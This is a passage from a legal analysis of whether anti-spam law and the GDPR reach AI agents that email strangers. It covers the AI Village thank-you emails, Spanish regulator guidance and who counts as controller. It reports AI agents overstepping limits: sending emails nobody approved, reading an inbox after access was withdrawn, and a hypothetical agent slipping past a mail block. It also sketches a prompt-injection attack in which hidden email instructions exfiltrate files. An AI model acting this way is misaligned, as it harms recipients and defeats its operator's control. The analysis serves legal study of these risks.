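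The directive doesn't define direct marketing. In *StWL v eprimo* (2021), a case about advertisements that appeared among the emails in people's inboxes, the Court of Justice looked at whether a communication had a commercial purpose and reached consumers directly and individually. The email thanking Pike, the one to Shevlin and the one telling Schneier about CAPTCHAs had no evident commercial purpose.

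Some authorities read "direct marketing" more broadly. In 2004 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, considered that Article 13 also covered marketing by charities and political organisations, such as fundraising. Its opinion did not bind courts and is hard to reconcile with the *eprimo* test, but that case involved an energy company, so the judges had no reason to consider charities. On this broader reading, the emails about the benefits tool would probably be direct marketing, because they promoted a non-profit's project.

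German courts also interpret "advertising" broadly. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that a request for customer feedback, sent with an invoice, was advertising because it helped the seller keep customers. German courts would probably apply the same reasoning to an operator who has an agent send compliments to potential clients. The Pike email is different because Sage had no product that Pike might buy.

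Article 13 also requires member states to let anyone with a legitimate interest in stopping a violation bring legal proceedings. A recipient in the EU may therefore be able to go to court over a single marketing email, which recipients cannot do under CAN-SPAM.

### Business addresses and higher fines in the UK

In Britain, regulation 22 of PECR requires consent for unsolicited marketing to individual subscribers, but not to corporate subscribers such as companies. The subscriber is whoever holds the account. Sole traders and small charities that are unincorporated associations count as individuals. If Shevlin received the agent's question at a Cambridge University address, the consent rule would not have applied even if the message had been marketing.

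An agent writing to a games journalist therefore has to determine whether the address belongs to a magazine or to a freelancer, which may not be clear from the address. Emailing the journalist to ask for consent is also risky, because the ICO generally treats a request for permission to send marketing as marketing.

Under UK law, a message can be direct marketing without being commercial. The ICO's *Planning ahead* treats campaigning and fundraising by charities as direct marketing. The emails about the benefits tool and the game would probably qualify, since their whole purpose was to persuade people to adopt or publicise something. A compliment probably would not, although a regulator could argue that the link under Pike's email makes it marketing. UK law has no equivalent of the American primary purpose test, so a small amount of promotion can turn an otherwise neutral message into direct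 marketing.

PECR has two exceptions to its consent requirement, known as soft opt-ins. One lets senders market products similar to those the recipient has bought or asked about buying. The other lets charities write to people who have supported them or expressed an interest in their work. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the charity exception, according to the ICO's *Guidance on direct marketing using electronic mail*, updated on 28 April 2026.

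Neither exception covers an agent that finds strangers online. The ICO says the organisation must obtain the contact details directly from the person and offer an opt-out at that moment. For the charity exception, the organisation must also have done this on or after 5 February 2026. An address taken from a code repository does not qualify because the organisation did not obtain it directly from the person.

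The 2025 Act also raised the maximum fine, but only from 5 February 2026. It had been £500,000, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The ICO can now fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its global turnover, whichever is higher. It can also compel witnesses to attend interviews and request technical reports, according to its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). These powers could help the ICO investigate an operator whose only account of events is that the agent did it.

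The threshold for a fine has also fallen. *Unlawful cookies* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the ICO can now fine a breach of the cookie rules even if it isn't serious. The Act changed enforcement across PECR, so the same should be true of marketing emails. Even so, the ICO is unlikely to pursue a handful of polite messages.

### Canada's wider definition of a commercial message

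CASL covers more messages than CAN-SPAM. A message is a "commercial electronic message" if it would be reasonable to conclude that one of its purposes, not necessarily the main one, is to encourage participation in a commercial activity. Anyone assessing the message must also consider the websites it links to and the contact information it contains. The activity must have a commercial character, but the person carrying it out need not expect a profit.

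The AI Village's promotional emails are harder to classify under this definition than under US law. Sage did not need to expect a profit, but the activity still has to be commercial in character, and it is not obvious that giving away a benefits checker is. Offering a game that carried advertising would probably qualify.

Whether the Schneier email was commercial depends partly on the pages it linked to. It was probably not commercial if the ledger only described the experiment, but it could be commercial in Canada if the page offered the agent's services for hire, even though the email included the words "No ask". An operator can't rule this out by reading the outgoing message alone, since an agent that runs its own website can change the page afterwards.

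Like the European rules, CASL requires consent before the first message, but consent can be implied from a published address. The person must have conspicuously published the address, or had someone publish it, without a statement refusing unsolicited commercial messages, and the message must be relevant to their business or official role. The sender must prove that these conditions are met.

An agent can often meet the conditions for implied consent. A games journalist whose address appears on a contact page for pitches has probably given implied consent to hear about a new game. An address found by the ".patch" method is hardly conspicuous, because it appears only when someone alters a web link. A guessed address doesn't qualify, even if it is correct, unless the person has also published it somewhere. The AI Village's agents invented most of the addresses they used, so their outreach would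 have lost the one exception that suited it.

The case of Compu-Finder, a Quebec training company, shows that a published address does not by itself establish implied consent. The company emailed advertisements for its courses to addresses it had found online. Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, rejected its claim of implied consent for a number of those addresses. Some came from directories that prohibited unsolicited messages, and the company had not shown that its courses were relevant to each recipient's work. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2020. An agent might be better able to prove implied consent, because it can read the recipient's page, note what they do and save a copy as evidence.

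Messages that rely on implied consent must still identify the sender, give contact details that stay valid for at least 60 days, and provide a way to unsubscribe. The maximum penalty is C$1 million for an individual and C$10 million for an organisation. CASL would also have let recipients sue, but the government suspended that part in 2017 before it took effect.

### Whether an agent is harvesting software

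Many anti-spam laws also restrict how senders collect addresses. In 2003, Congress found that many bulk senders used programs to gather large numbers of addresses from websites. The American, Canadian and Australian rules differ in whether they depend on the method of collection or on the software.

CAN-SPAM's address-harvesting rule covers addresses obtained "using an automated means" from a website which, at the time, displayed a notice that its operator would not transfer users' addresses to others for sending email. An agent that reads an address from a web page is plausibly an automated means, whatever it was designed to do. But the rule only makes an existing violation worse, namely sending an unlawful commercial email, so harvesting an address for a thank-you note does not break it.

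The notice must also promise something about what the website itself will do with the addresses. GitHub's ban on using its data for unsolicited email restricts what users do. A privacy policy that promises not to sell users' addresses to marketers might come closer to what the statute requires. Few operators will know whether their agent encountered such a notice, but the rule also applies to knowledge that a court can infer from the circumstances.

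A parallel rule covers programs that generate possible addresses by combining names, letters or numbers "into numerous permutations". In 2015, long before agents raised the question, a reader of the FTC's website asked whether sales software that guesses people's addresses counts as a dictionary attack. A single guess based on a person's name and employer does not sound like numerous permutations, but an agent that tries 20 variants to find one that doesn't bounce is much closer to what the statute describes.

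Canada's federal privacy statute for the private sector, PIPEDA, normally allows organisations to collect some personal information without consent, but not email addresses collected with a computer program "designed or marketed primarily" for finding and collecting them. Because this rule is part of a privacy statute, it applies whether or not the resulting email is spam. PIPEDA mainly covers organisations engaged in commercial activity, and excludes information that an individual collects for purely personal purposes.

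Australia's Spam Act 2003 prohibits supplying, acquiring or using address-harvesting software, subject to exceptions. It defines this as software "specifically designed or marketed" for searching the internet for electronic addresses and collecting them. The ban on use does not apply if the use has no connection with sending unlawful commercial messages.

A general-purpose agent does not fit the Canadian or Australian definition of harvesting software well, because its makers design and market it for many tasks, such as booking travel and writing code, even though it can also find addresses. By the same reasoning, a web browser is not harvesting software just because people use it to look up addresses.

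However, an agent that needs 500 addresses might write a short script that visits university staff pages and extracts everything containing an "@" sign. The script has no other function, so it is probably harvesting software, although the agent isn't. The operator may have acquired and used a prohibited tool in Australia without knowing that it existed. A ready-made add-on that its seller advertises as a way for agents to find sales contacts would be an even clearer case.

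Australian law also covers any "harvested-address list", meaning a collection of addresses that is to any extent attributable, directly or indirectly, to harvesting software. An agent that buys contact details from a data broker could therefore have a legal problem even if it never scrapes a page. Canada has a similar rule for organisations that use addresses someone collected with a harvesting program.

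None of these rules seems to cover the lookup of Pike's address. The agent used ordinary tools to read one address from a public commit, and sent a message that did not try to sell anything.

### How the four cases compare

The results below assume that the recipient is in the country whose law is being applied and, for the GDPR, that the operator is within its territorial scope. The cold sales pitches are for comparison.

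| Email | CAN-SPAM (US) | Article 13 (EU) | PECR (UK) | CASL (Canada) | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note to Pike | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Applies |
| Benefits tool and puzzle game | Probably not covered, unless the product is commercial | Unclear | Probably covered; consent needed for individual subscribers | Unclear; a published work address may imply consent | Applies to data about named people |
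| Question to Shevlin | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Applies, unless the activity is purely personal |
| Report to Schneier | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, depending on the linked pages | Applies, unless the activity is purely personal |
| Pitches for a $299 audit | Covered | Covered; rules for businesses vary | Covered; no consent needed for companies | Covered; a published work address may imply consent | Applies to data about named people |

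The anti-spam statutes do not cover the thank-you note because legislators wrote them to control advertising. But some of the harms listed in CAN-SPAM's findings do not depend on advertising, such as the time people spend reading and discarding unwanted mail and the risk that wanted messages will get lost among it. A few hundred agents sending compliments every day could cause both harms.

American legislators also have a constitutional reason to limit anti-spam laws to advertising, since the First Amendment protects other speech more strongly. In 2008 Virginia's Supreme Court struck down the state's criminal spam law, which prohibited senders of bulk email from falsifying its origin, because the law also covered anonymous political and religious messages. Property law offers little protection against non-commercial email either. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held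 that a former employee's critical emails to thousands of Intel staff weren't trespass because they neither damaged the company's computers nor impaired their operation.

American telephone law is stricter about some messages that sell nothing. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires prior consent for a call to a mobile phone that uses an artificial or prerecorded voice, except in an emergency. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. If an agent had called Pike's mobile and read out the same thanks in a synthetic voice, Pike might have been able to claim $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that district courts do not have to follow the commission's interpretation of the statute, but the argument that an AI-generated voice is artificial is strong even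 without the commission's support.

The GDPR still applies to the thank-you note, because it governs the use of Pike's name and address whether or not the message sells anything. The rules can be stricter for such a note than for a shop's newsletter to its customers. In *Inteligo Media* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company that meets the exception for existing customers in Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive does not also need a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR to send them its newsletter. The agent's note is neither marketing nor addressed to a customer, so the exception does not cover it, and the agent's operator has to justify using the address under the GDPR's general rules.

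## Spain's guidance on AI agents and the question of who is the controller

The February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) treats an AI agent as a tool and keeps responsibility with whoever uses it. This makes it hard for an operator to argue that nobody decided to use a recipient's data because the agent chose the recipient itself. The point matters because recipients can do little with their GDPR rights unless a controller has to respect them.

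Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, calls the 71-page guidance one of the most comprehensive assessments of agents and data protection so far. The guidance is a regulator's opinion and does not bind courts. The AEPD wrote it for organisations and did not cover domestic use, though it notes that such use may also raise compliance questions.

### The agent as an office assistant

The AEPD's main example is a business trip. An agent finds a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks the weather and exchange rates, buys the tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. An office assistant or an outside travel agency could do the same work with the same data. The AEPD says the analysis of purpose, lawful basis and data minimisation would be the same in each case. It therefore suggests that organisations imagine people doing the agent's work, then consider what the software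 changes.

This method gives a quick answer to who was the controller for the thank-you email to Rob Pike. If Sage had told an office assistant to do kind things for people, and the assistant had looked up Pike's address and written to him, few lawyers would doubt that Sage was the controller.

Software does change some things. The AEPD warns that an agent may take a different path each time it runs and introduce new purposes. But it also says that the level of autonomy is a design decision for the controller, and describes four levels:

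- the agent proposes and a human acts;
- the agent and a human work together;
- the agent acts, but consults a human or needs approval;
- the agent acts and a human observes.

The AI Village ran at the last of these levels in December 2025. By the AEPD's reasoning, the agents' independence does not reduce Sage's responsibility, because Sage chose to give it to them.

The AEPD also warns organisations against blaming the employee who was supposed to supervise the agent. That employee can have clearly assigned duties, but the controller must still choose and design the system carefully.

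Two law firms emphasise different parts of the guidance. Inside Privacy summarises it as saying that an agent can carry out the processing but cannot be responsible for it. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) stresses that it is harder to work out who is responsible when an agent acts autonomously. These readings are compatible, since the difficulty is mostly in dividing responsibility among several companies.

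### How the AEPD assigns roles

If an agent runs entirely on the controller's own machines, the AEPD sees no need to look for other responsible parties. But most agents use outside services, and the role of each service depends on what data it receives and why. The examples in the last column of the table below apply the AEPD's categories to an agent that writes to strangers.

| What the agent does | Role of the outside organisation, according to the AEPD | Example |
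|---|---|---|
| Gets information that is not personal, without revealing who the user is | None | Checking the date of a public holiday |
| Sends personal data to a service that works for the controller | Processor | Sending a recipient's name to a language model hosted elsewhere |
| Gets personal data from another body's records | Usually a separate controller | Reading an address in a public register |
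| Sends personal data to another organisation | Depends on the relationship, as it would without an agent | Telling a charity about a possible donor |
| Runs entirely as another company's service | Processor | Using a rented assistant |

These roles can change. A company that hosts a language model is a processor while it only answers the agent's prompts. If it also uses the prompts to train its next model, it is pursuing its own purpose. The AEPD accepts that such reuse may be lawful, but expects the controller to check the supplier's terms for it.

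The controller must also map where the data goes and identify each organisation's role. This is difficult when the agent selects its own services while it runs. The AEPD suggests measures such as lists of approved services, hard limits on the number of steps, and compulsory human supervision for tools that could have a greater impact. An operator who cannot predict which services an agent will use could at least restrict it to services whose terms someone has read.

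### The rule of 2

The guidance also contains a simple security test called the "rule of 2", which comes from browser security and has been adapted for agents by several authors, including Meta. Under this rule, an agent should not have all three of these abilities without restriction: processing information from uncontrolled sources, accessing sensitive information, and acting automatically.

The AEPD's example is an agent that answers email. Anyone can send it a message, including one with hidden instructions. If the agent can also read its user's files and reply without approval, an attacker could instruct it to send those files back. The AEPD says that organisations should not allow this configuration, and sets a condition for each combination of two abilities:

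- An agent that reads uncontrolled information and can access sensitive information must not take any action with effects inside or outside the organisation without human supervision.
- An agent that can access sensitive information and acts automatically may only use information whose integrity and security somebody has guaranteed.
- An agent that reads uncontrolled information and acts automatically must have no access to sensitive information or personal data.

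The last condition, read literally, would rule out the AI Village's thank-you campaign. The agents browsed the open web and sent email automatically, so under this condition they should have had no access to personal data, but emailing a particular person requires using personal data. The only remaining option would be for a human to approve each message.

That reading probably goes further than the rule's purpose requires. The rule is meant to stop attackers from extracting confidential information, and an agent that holds only a programmer's public address has little to leak. But the risk grows once recipients reply, because the agent's mailbox then contains private correspondence and instructions from strangers. The AEPD describes the rule as a minimum focused on cybersecurity, so an agent can satisfy it and still lack a lawful basis for its emails.

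### Purposes and essential means

The guidance is based on Article 4(7) of the GDPR, which defines the controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, or why and how it is done. The EDPB explains in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) that this depends on who actually makes those decisions, so a contract that calls a company a processor does not make it one.

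A controller must decide on both the purposes and the means of processing, but it can leave some of the means to a processor. Under EDPB guidance, only the controller may determine the essential means, such as which data to process, how long to process it, who may have access to it, and whose data it is. The processor may decide non-essential means, such as the choice of software and detailed security measures. For example, a payroll company may choose its own accounting program, but the employer decides whom to pay.

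An agent with a broad goal reverses this division, because it chooses whose data to process and which data to use, while the human chooses the software. In the AI Village, Claude Opus 4.5 picked Pike, found an email address and kept a record of the contact. If an outside company had made the same choices, it would look much more like a controller than a processor.

Several passages in the guidelines nonetheless suggest that the operator is the controller. The EDPB suggests asking why the processing is happening and who decided that it should happen for a particular purpose. It considers that someone can be a controller without seeing the data, for example by adjusting a service's settings in a way that influences whose data it processes. Someone can also be a controller without deliberately targeting personal data. An instruction to help "a variety of different humans" influences whose data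 an agent will process, even though it names nobody.

The EDPB's example of a marketing department is even closer. The department has considerable independence in deciding whom to target, what data to use and how to reach people. The company is still the controller, because the campaign is part of its business and serves its purposes. So an organisation can determine the essential means through a part of itself that makes the detailed choices. However, the guidelines predate today's agents, and the department in the example consists of people.

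### Joint control in Wirtschaftsakademie and Fashion ID

The Court of Justice has interpreted the definition broadly in cases where one party relied on technology that another party had designed. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. The company never saw the underlying data, but the court held that it was a joint controller with Facebook because it had created the page and could choose criteria for the statistics, such as visitors' age or location.

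*Fashion ID* (2019) concerned an online clothing shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they did not click it or have a Facebook account. The shop could not control what data the button sent, but it knew the button collected and sent data, and it benefited from the extra publicity. The court held that the shop and Facebook were joint controllers of the collection and transmission.

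The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. A joint controller is responsible only for the operations whose purposes and means it helps to determine, and joint controllers need not share responsibility equally.

These judgments make it hard for an operator to avoid responsibility by saying that the software handled the details. An operator who connects an agent to a browser and a mailbox knows that it can collect addresses and send messages, just as the shop knew what the button did. But in both cases a company had designed the part that the other party did not control, so the court did not have to decide what happens if no person made the relevant choice.

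### Whether letting an agent decide is itself a decision

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. This distinction supports the argument that an operator determines the purposes and means simply by deploying an agent. The operator sets the purpose by choosing a goal, and chooses the means by deciding to let software pursue that goal with certain tools. Everything the agent then does follows from those decisions.

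A pollster whose machine dials random telephone numbers is in a similar position. The pollster has not chosen to call any particular person, but has chosen to select people at random, and is plainly responsible for the calls. Using a language model to select people is just as much a decision.

An operator could reply that the pollster at least decided to make calls. Binksmith asked for acts of kindness, and an agent could have done these without contacting anyone, for example by correcting errors in a public encyclopaedia. On this view, Sage decided to run an experiment, but nobody determined the purpose of thanking Pike. The GDPR requires a purpose to be specific, and it would be odd if a goal were too vague to count as a specified purpose but clear enough to make someone a controller.

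An operator that sets only a vague purpose should still count as a controller, because purpose limitation governs how a controller must behave, while Article 4(7) defines who the controller is. Otherwise, operators could escape the GDPR by breaking one of its main rules. Since *Google Spain*, the Court of Justice has also said that the definition should be broad enough to give people effective and complete protection.

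The objection is weaker for a goal such as kindness, which normally involves other people. The AI Village's agents also had mailboxes and had already written to hundreds of strangers that autumn. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), Jehovah's Witnesses had taken notes about people they visited while preaching from door to door. The court held that their religious community could be a joint controller even though it had no access to the notes and had given no written instructions about them. It was enough that the community organised and encouraged the preaching and knew in general terms that its members processed data to spread their faith. Sage organised the agents' activity and knew in similarly general terms what it could involve.

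The agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier is a harder case. According to its email, its operator had told it to turn $4.75 into $10. Writing to a security expert about CAPTCHAs did not obviously serve that goal, so the operator seems to have had less influence on the purpose of the message. But the operator had apparently forbidden the agent to use their identity, which suggests they expected it to deal with other people. A court would probably still treat the operator as the controller, but it would have to rely more on the operator's decision to let the agent act freely than on the goal the operator set.

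Suppose instead that someone asks an agent to sort a photo library, and the agent emails a photographer to ask who took one of the pictures. The operator may have had no reason to expect any message. But once the operator reads the log or receives a reply, the operator decides whether to keep the address and let the agent continue, and so determines, at least from then on, what happens to the data.

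Reed and colleagues object more broadly that regulation usually assumes the responsible person can both foresee a risk and control it, and that agents weaken both abilities. Developers know about a model's flaws but not how people will use it, while users know what they plan to do with it but may not know about the flaws. Reed and colleagues also point out that when people act through human representatives or machines, their liability still generally depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took.

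This is a good reason not to punish operators for every surprise, but it doesn't justify saying that there is no controller. Someone has to answer a request for access or delete an address, whether or not anyone is at fault. The GDPR deals with blame separately, since a regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. Reed and colleagues also leave primary responsibility with the user, and would add duties for suppliers that shape the risk.

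### An employee who uses data for private ends

The EDPB presumes that an organisation is the controller when its staff process data as part of its activities. But an employee who takes customers' data for a private purpose, such as starting a competing business, becomes the controller instead of the employer. The employer may still be responsible for failing to prevent this.

An internal auditor with a grudge against the British supermarket chain Morrisons, his employer, published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable (liable for an employee's wrong without having committed one itself), because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than the company's business.

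An agent that pursues an unexpected goal is only partly comparable to this auditor. The AEPD does recognise that an agent's goals can diverge from those of its user or organisation, which it calls "misalignment". But the auditor was a person whom regulators and courts could hold responsible, whereas a program cannot be a controller under Article 4(7). It also cannot be sued or own money to pay a fine. If the operator's responsibility ended when the agent departed from its goal, that responsibility would not pass to anyone else.

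When agents behave unexpectedly, their behaviour usually does not resemble a vendetta. Opus wrote to Pike because it was trying to do what Sage had asked, like an employee who follows a vague instruction too enthusiastically but is still doing the employer's work.

The comparison helps an operator more on the question of precautions. ComplyCloud describes a Danish case in which an employee of the retailer Salling deliberately broke company rules, for example by letting a former employee into the building. Denmark's regulator concluded that several of the employee's actions went beyond what Salling could reasonably have been expected to prepare for. An operator could make a similar argument if it had blocked outgoing mail and its agent found an obscure way around the block. Sage could not make that argument, because it had given its agents mailboxes and knew how the agents had used them.

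Controllers have even less room for such excuses when people claim compensation. In *juris* (2024), a German lawyer kept receiving direct marketing from a legal database company after objecting to it. The company blamed an employee who had not followed instructions. The Court of Justice held that a controller cannot avoid liability merely by pointing to a mistake by someone acting under its authority, though the lawyer still had to prove actual damage. An operator would probably find it no easier to avoid liability by blaming software.

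### A processor that departs from its instructions

Under Article 28(10), a processor that ignores its instructions and determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The EDPB gives the example of a marketing company that receives a client's customer list to advertise the client's products and then uses the list to develop its own business.

The main judgment on this point is *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (C-683/21, 2023). Lithuania's public health centre chose a company to develop an app for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. The app went online in April 2020, and its privacy policy named both organisations as controllers. The centre never bought the app because it did not obtain the funding. When Lithuania's regulator fined the centre €12,000, the centre argued that the company alone was the controller.

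The Court of Justice held that an organisation that commissions an app can be a controller if it helped to determine the purposes and means of the processing, even if it processed no data itself, did not expressly agree to particular operations and never acquired the app. The organisation is not a controller if, before the app became available to the public, it expressly objected to the app's release and to the resulting processing.

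This is one of the best authorities for treating an agent's operator as the controller, because the centre's responsibility did not depend on approving each step. But the centre helped decide specific matters, including the questions put to the app's users, whereas an operator who gives an agent a one-line goal decides much less.

The court also held that a regulator can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, with three exceptions. These apply if the processor:

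- processes the data for its own purposes;
- processes it in a way that is incompatible with the framework or arrangements set by the controller;
- processes it in such a way that the controller cannot reasonably be considered to have consented.

An operator whose agent ignores an explicit ban on emailing strangers would have difficulty using the last exception, because the agent is not a processor. Article 4(8) limits that role to the same kinds of persons and bodies that can be controllers under Article 4(7), and the EDPB adds that a processor must be a separate entity from the controller. Software that the operator runs is part of the operator's equipment. The exceptions are meant for cases where the controller dealt with someone else who could have followed the instructions and is responsible for not doing so.

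For the same reason, telling an agent not to email strangers is different from objecting to a company's plan to release an app. The instruction is more like a setting in the operator's own system, and the operator has to check that it works. It can still be evidence that the operator took care, which matters when a regulator decides whether to impose a fine.

The comparison does work if an outside company provides the agent. If that company changes the agent's behaviour for its own benefit, against the customer's instructions, it can become a controller under Article 28(10).

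### Model developers, software authors and hosts

The model developer has a large practical influence on whom an agent contacts. A model that can name a few hundred famous programmers from its training will tend to suggest them. But this influence does not make the developer a controller unless it also has its own purpose for the processing. The developer of the model that wrote to Pike had no evident purpose of its own in thanking him. Being paid for the use of the model does not create one, because the EDPB does not count a mere commercial benefit as a purpose.

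If the developer also hosts the model and receives Pike's name in a prompt, it is probably a processor for that prompt. It becomes a controller for any data it keeps for its own training. If it only publishes the model for others to download and run, it receives no data from the operator and has no obvious role in the email. (The lawfulness of using people's data to train the model in the first place is a separate matter.)

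The agent software's developer is usually even further from being a controller. Someone who publishes a free program does not become a controller just because someone else uses it. The GDPR's preamble encourages software producers to consider data protection, but the legal duties fall on controllers and processors.

There could be an exception if a program tells every agent by default to look for potential users and email them a link to the program's website. The author would then have chosen a category of recipients and would benefit from the publicity, as the shop in *Fashion ID* did. The author and the operator could plausibly be joint controllers, even if the author never sees an address.

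A company that only rents out a server is normally a processor for the data on it. The EDPB gives the example of a host storing encrypted files for an employer without deciding anything about their contents. It treats a mail provider such as Gmail as a controller for the traffic and billing data it needs to run its service, but not for the contents of messages it only transmits. The controller for those contents is normally the person the message originates from. An agent is not a person, so this again suggests that the operator is the controller.

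### Instinct and companies that sell assistants

Responsibility is harder to divide when a company sells a finished assistant, because the company designs and hosts the agent and decides when it must ask for permission. A recent example is Instinct, an invitation-only assistant from the American company Spear Street Technology, which users connect to their email, calendars and messages and give tasks by text. According to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported in August 2026 that Instinct had sent an "innocuous" email on Stanton's behalf that nobody had approved.

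Testers also complained that Instinct kept summarising an inbox after its user had disconnected it. ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that the terms of service let the assistant make binding agreements for its users. The evidence comes from a few early testers. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, also AI-written, classifies the case as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had documented actual harm.

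Nothing suggests that the GDPR applied to these tests in San Francisco, but they show how it would divide responsibility if a company offered such an assistant in Europe. Under the AEPD's approach, the company would be a processor when it sends an email the user asked for, because the user chose the purpose and the recipient, and the company provided a service.

The company would be a controller for its own uses of the data. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says the company may use certain information to "provide, develop, and improve" its services. Improving a product for future customers is the company's own purpose, so the company would need its own lawful basis for using any data about the people its users write to. These people never accepted the policy, which defines "you" as the user.

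An email that nobody approved falls between these two cases. The user gave the assistant access to the mailbox, presumably so it could send messages. But the company decided to let it send some without confirmation, and the AEPD regards the level of autonomy as the controller's decision. If users could not change this setting, or did not know about it, there would be a good argument that the company was at least a joint controller. If a user had deliberately turned confirmation off, the user would look more like the operator of any other agent.

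A processor may act only on the controller's instructions, and a user who disconnects an inbox withdraws the instruction to read it. A company that keeps reading the messages can hardly claim to do so on the user's behalf, although a short technical delay might be excusable.

The division matters particularly if the user is a private individual, because the household exemption may cover the user but does not cover the company that provides the assistant.

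### Russmedia and the limits of being a platform

The Court of Justice's December 2025 decision in *Russmedia* (C-492/23) makes it harder for a company that sells assistants to describe itself as a neutral platform that only carries out its users' wishes. In that case, an unknown person had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site saying that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

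The court held that the site's operator and the person who had posted the advertisement were joint controllers. The operator published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, although it had not written the text of this one. Its terms gave it the right to copy, distribute and modify users' content and pass it to partners. It also arranged the advertisements in categories and let people post them anonymously.

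As a controller, the operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check whether the person posting was the person described. If they were different people, it had to refuse publication unless the person described had explicitly consented or another exception applied. It could not avoid these duties by relying on the EU rules that protect hosting companies from liability for their users' content.

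Whether the comparison holds for an assistant depends heavily on the company's terms. ClawBeat reports that Instinct's terms gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to use its users' material to train AI models. A company that reserves such rights over correspondence resembles the operator of the classifieds site more than a host that stores encrypted files. A company that only transmits messages and claims no rights over them could still argue that it is a processor.

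The duties in the judgment concern sensitive data on a site open to everyone, whereas an email usually reaches one person, so the judgment does not mean that assistant companies must check every email. It is more directly relevant to websites that publish what agents write, such as a blog host or a public archive of agents' conversations. If an agent published claims about someone's health on such a site, the site could be a joint controller even though neither it nor the operator had written them.

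### The British and Irish regulators

Like the AEPD, the ICO leaves responsibility with organisations in its early thinking of January 2026. One of the new risks it lists is that organisations might define their purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks. That treats an agent's vague goal as a fault in the organisation's planning, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that a vague goal leaves nobody responsible. According to Inside Privacy, the Dutch regulator similarly warned in February 2026 that organisations using highly autonomous agents remain fully accountable under the GDPR.

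Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU authority for many large technology companies, has focused on people who write to someone whose account an AI agent can read. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, it says that agents connected to private messages raise significant issues for these third parties, who probably don't know that the agent exists or might process their data.

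A stranger who replies to an agent's email joins this group. Guido van Rossum's reply, "Stop", went to a mailbox that an agent was reading. The message he had received came openly from an AI system, but someone who answers an email that appears to come from a human has no such warning.

The commission said several companies had planned to train their models on data from private messages but had now committed not to. It considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. It also obtained commitments from several companies about sensitive data, such as health information, and said it would take further action if necessary.

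These commitments cover only model training, so they do not stop an agent from reading a third party's message, remembering it or using it to write to someone else. The statement does not name the companies or identify the controller when an agent contacts a stranger. The commission says it will keep examining other data protection issues raised by agents, so it may still address that question.

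## A student's agent writes to a philosopher: the exemption for private activity

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", a rule lawyers call the household exemption. Sage could not use the exemption because it is an organisation, but a student who runs an agent out of curiosity might be able to.

### The agent that Alexander Yue built

Alexander Yue studies physics and computer science at Stanford University. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, Yue wrote a stripped-down agent in 306 lines of code. It had web access, memory that carried over between sessions, and limited credit for using its language model, Claude Sonnet. Yue told it to decide "what it wants to do" and "who it will become".

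Yue thinks the agent inferred from its limited credit that each session had to be meaningful. It turned to philosophy papers, and in late February 2026 it emailed Henry Shevlin, then at the University of Cambridge, about a recent paper on AI and consciousness. The subject line was "A note from an unusual reader", and in the second paragraph the agent disclosed that a language model had written the email. It also wrote to a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind.

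Shevlin replied, but the other two did not. The agent never read Shevlin's reply, and Yue told Fast Company that an error may have been the cause. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious*, says instead that the agent had used up its token budget, the cap on how much text it could process. Either way, the agent would not have read a request to delete Shevlin's address. Shevlin could not have sent the request to Yue until Yue came forward, which took most of a month.

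These accounts give no sign that Yue was selling anything or working for anyone. Yue was in California, and whether European law applies to an operator there is a separate question. The exemption itself is easier to test by imagining a student in Lisbon running the same agent.

### The unknown operator of "Isabella Cognita"

Cameron Berg, an AI researcher, published a study in October 2025 on whether language models report having subjective experience. Some months later Berg received an email signed "Isabella Cognita", whose author disclosed that it was an agent running on Claude Opus 5. In the email, quoted in Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, the agent offered to make its "first-person access" to such questions useful to Berg's research. Berg has received quite a few such emails, according to nra.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta apziņas pētnieki saņem dīvainus e-pastus no mākslīgā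 intelekta* (2026).

Nobody appears to have publicly identified Cognita's operator, so Berg cannot tell whether the GDPR's duties could apply. The exemption might cover the email if a student ran Cognita as a hobby, but it would not if a start-up sent the same email for publicity. An operator who wanted to rely on the exemption would probably have to come forward and explain the project's purpose, since nobody else knows it.

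### Letters and address books in recital 18

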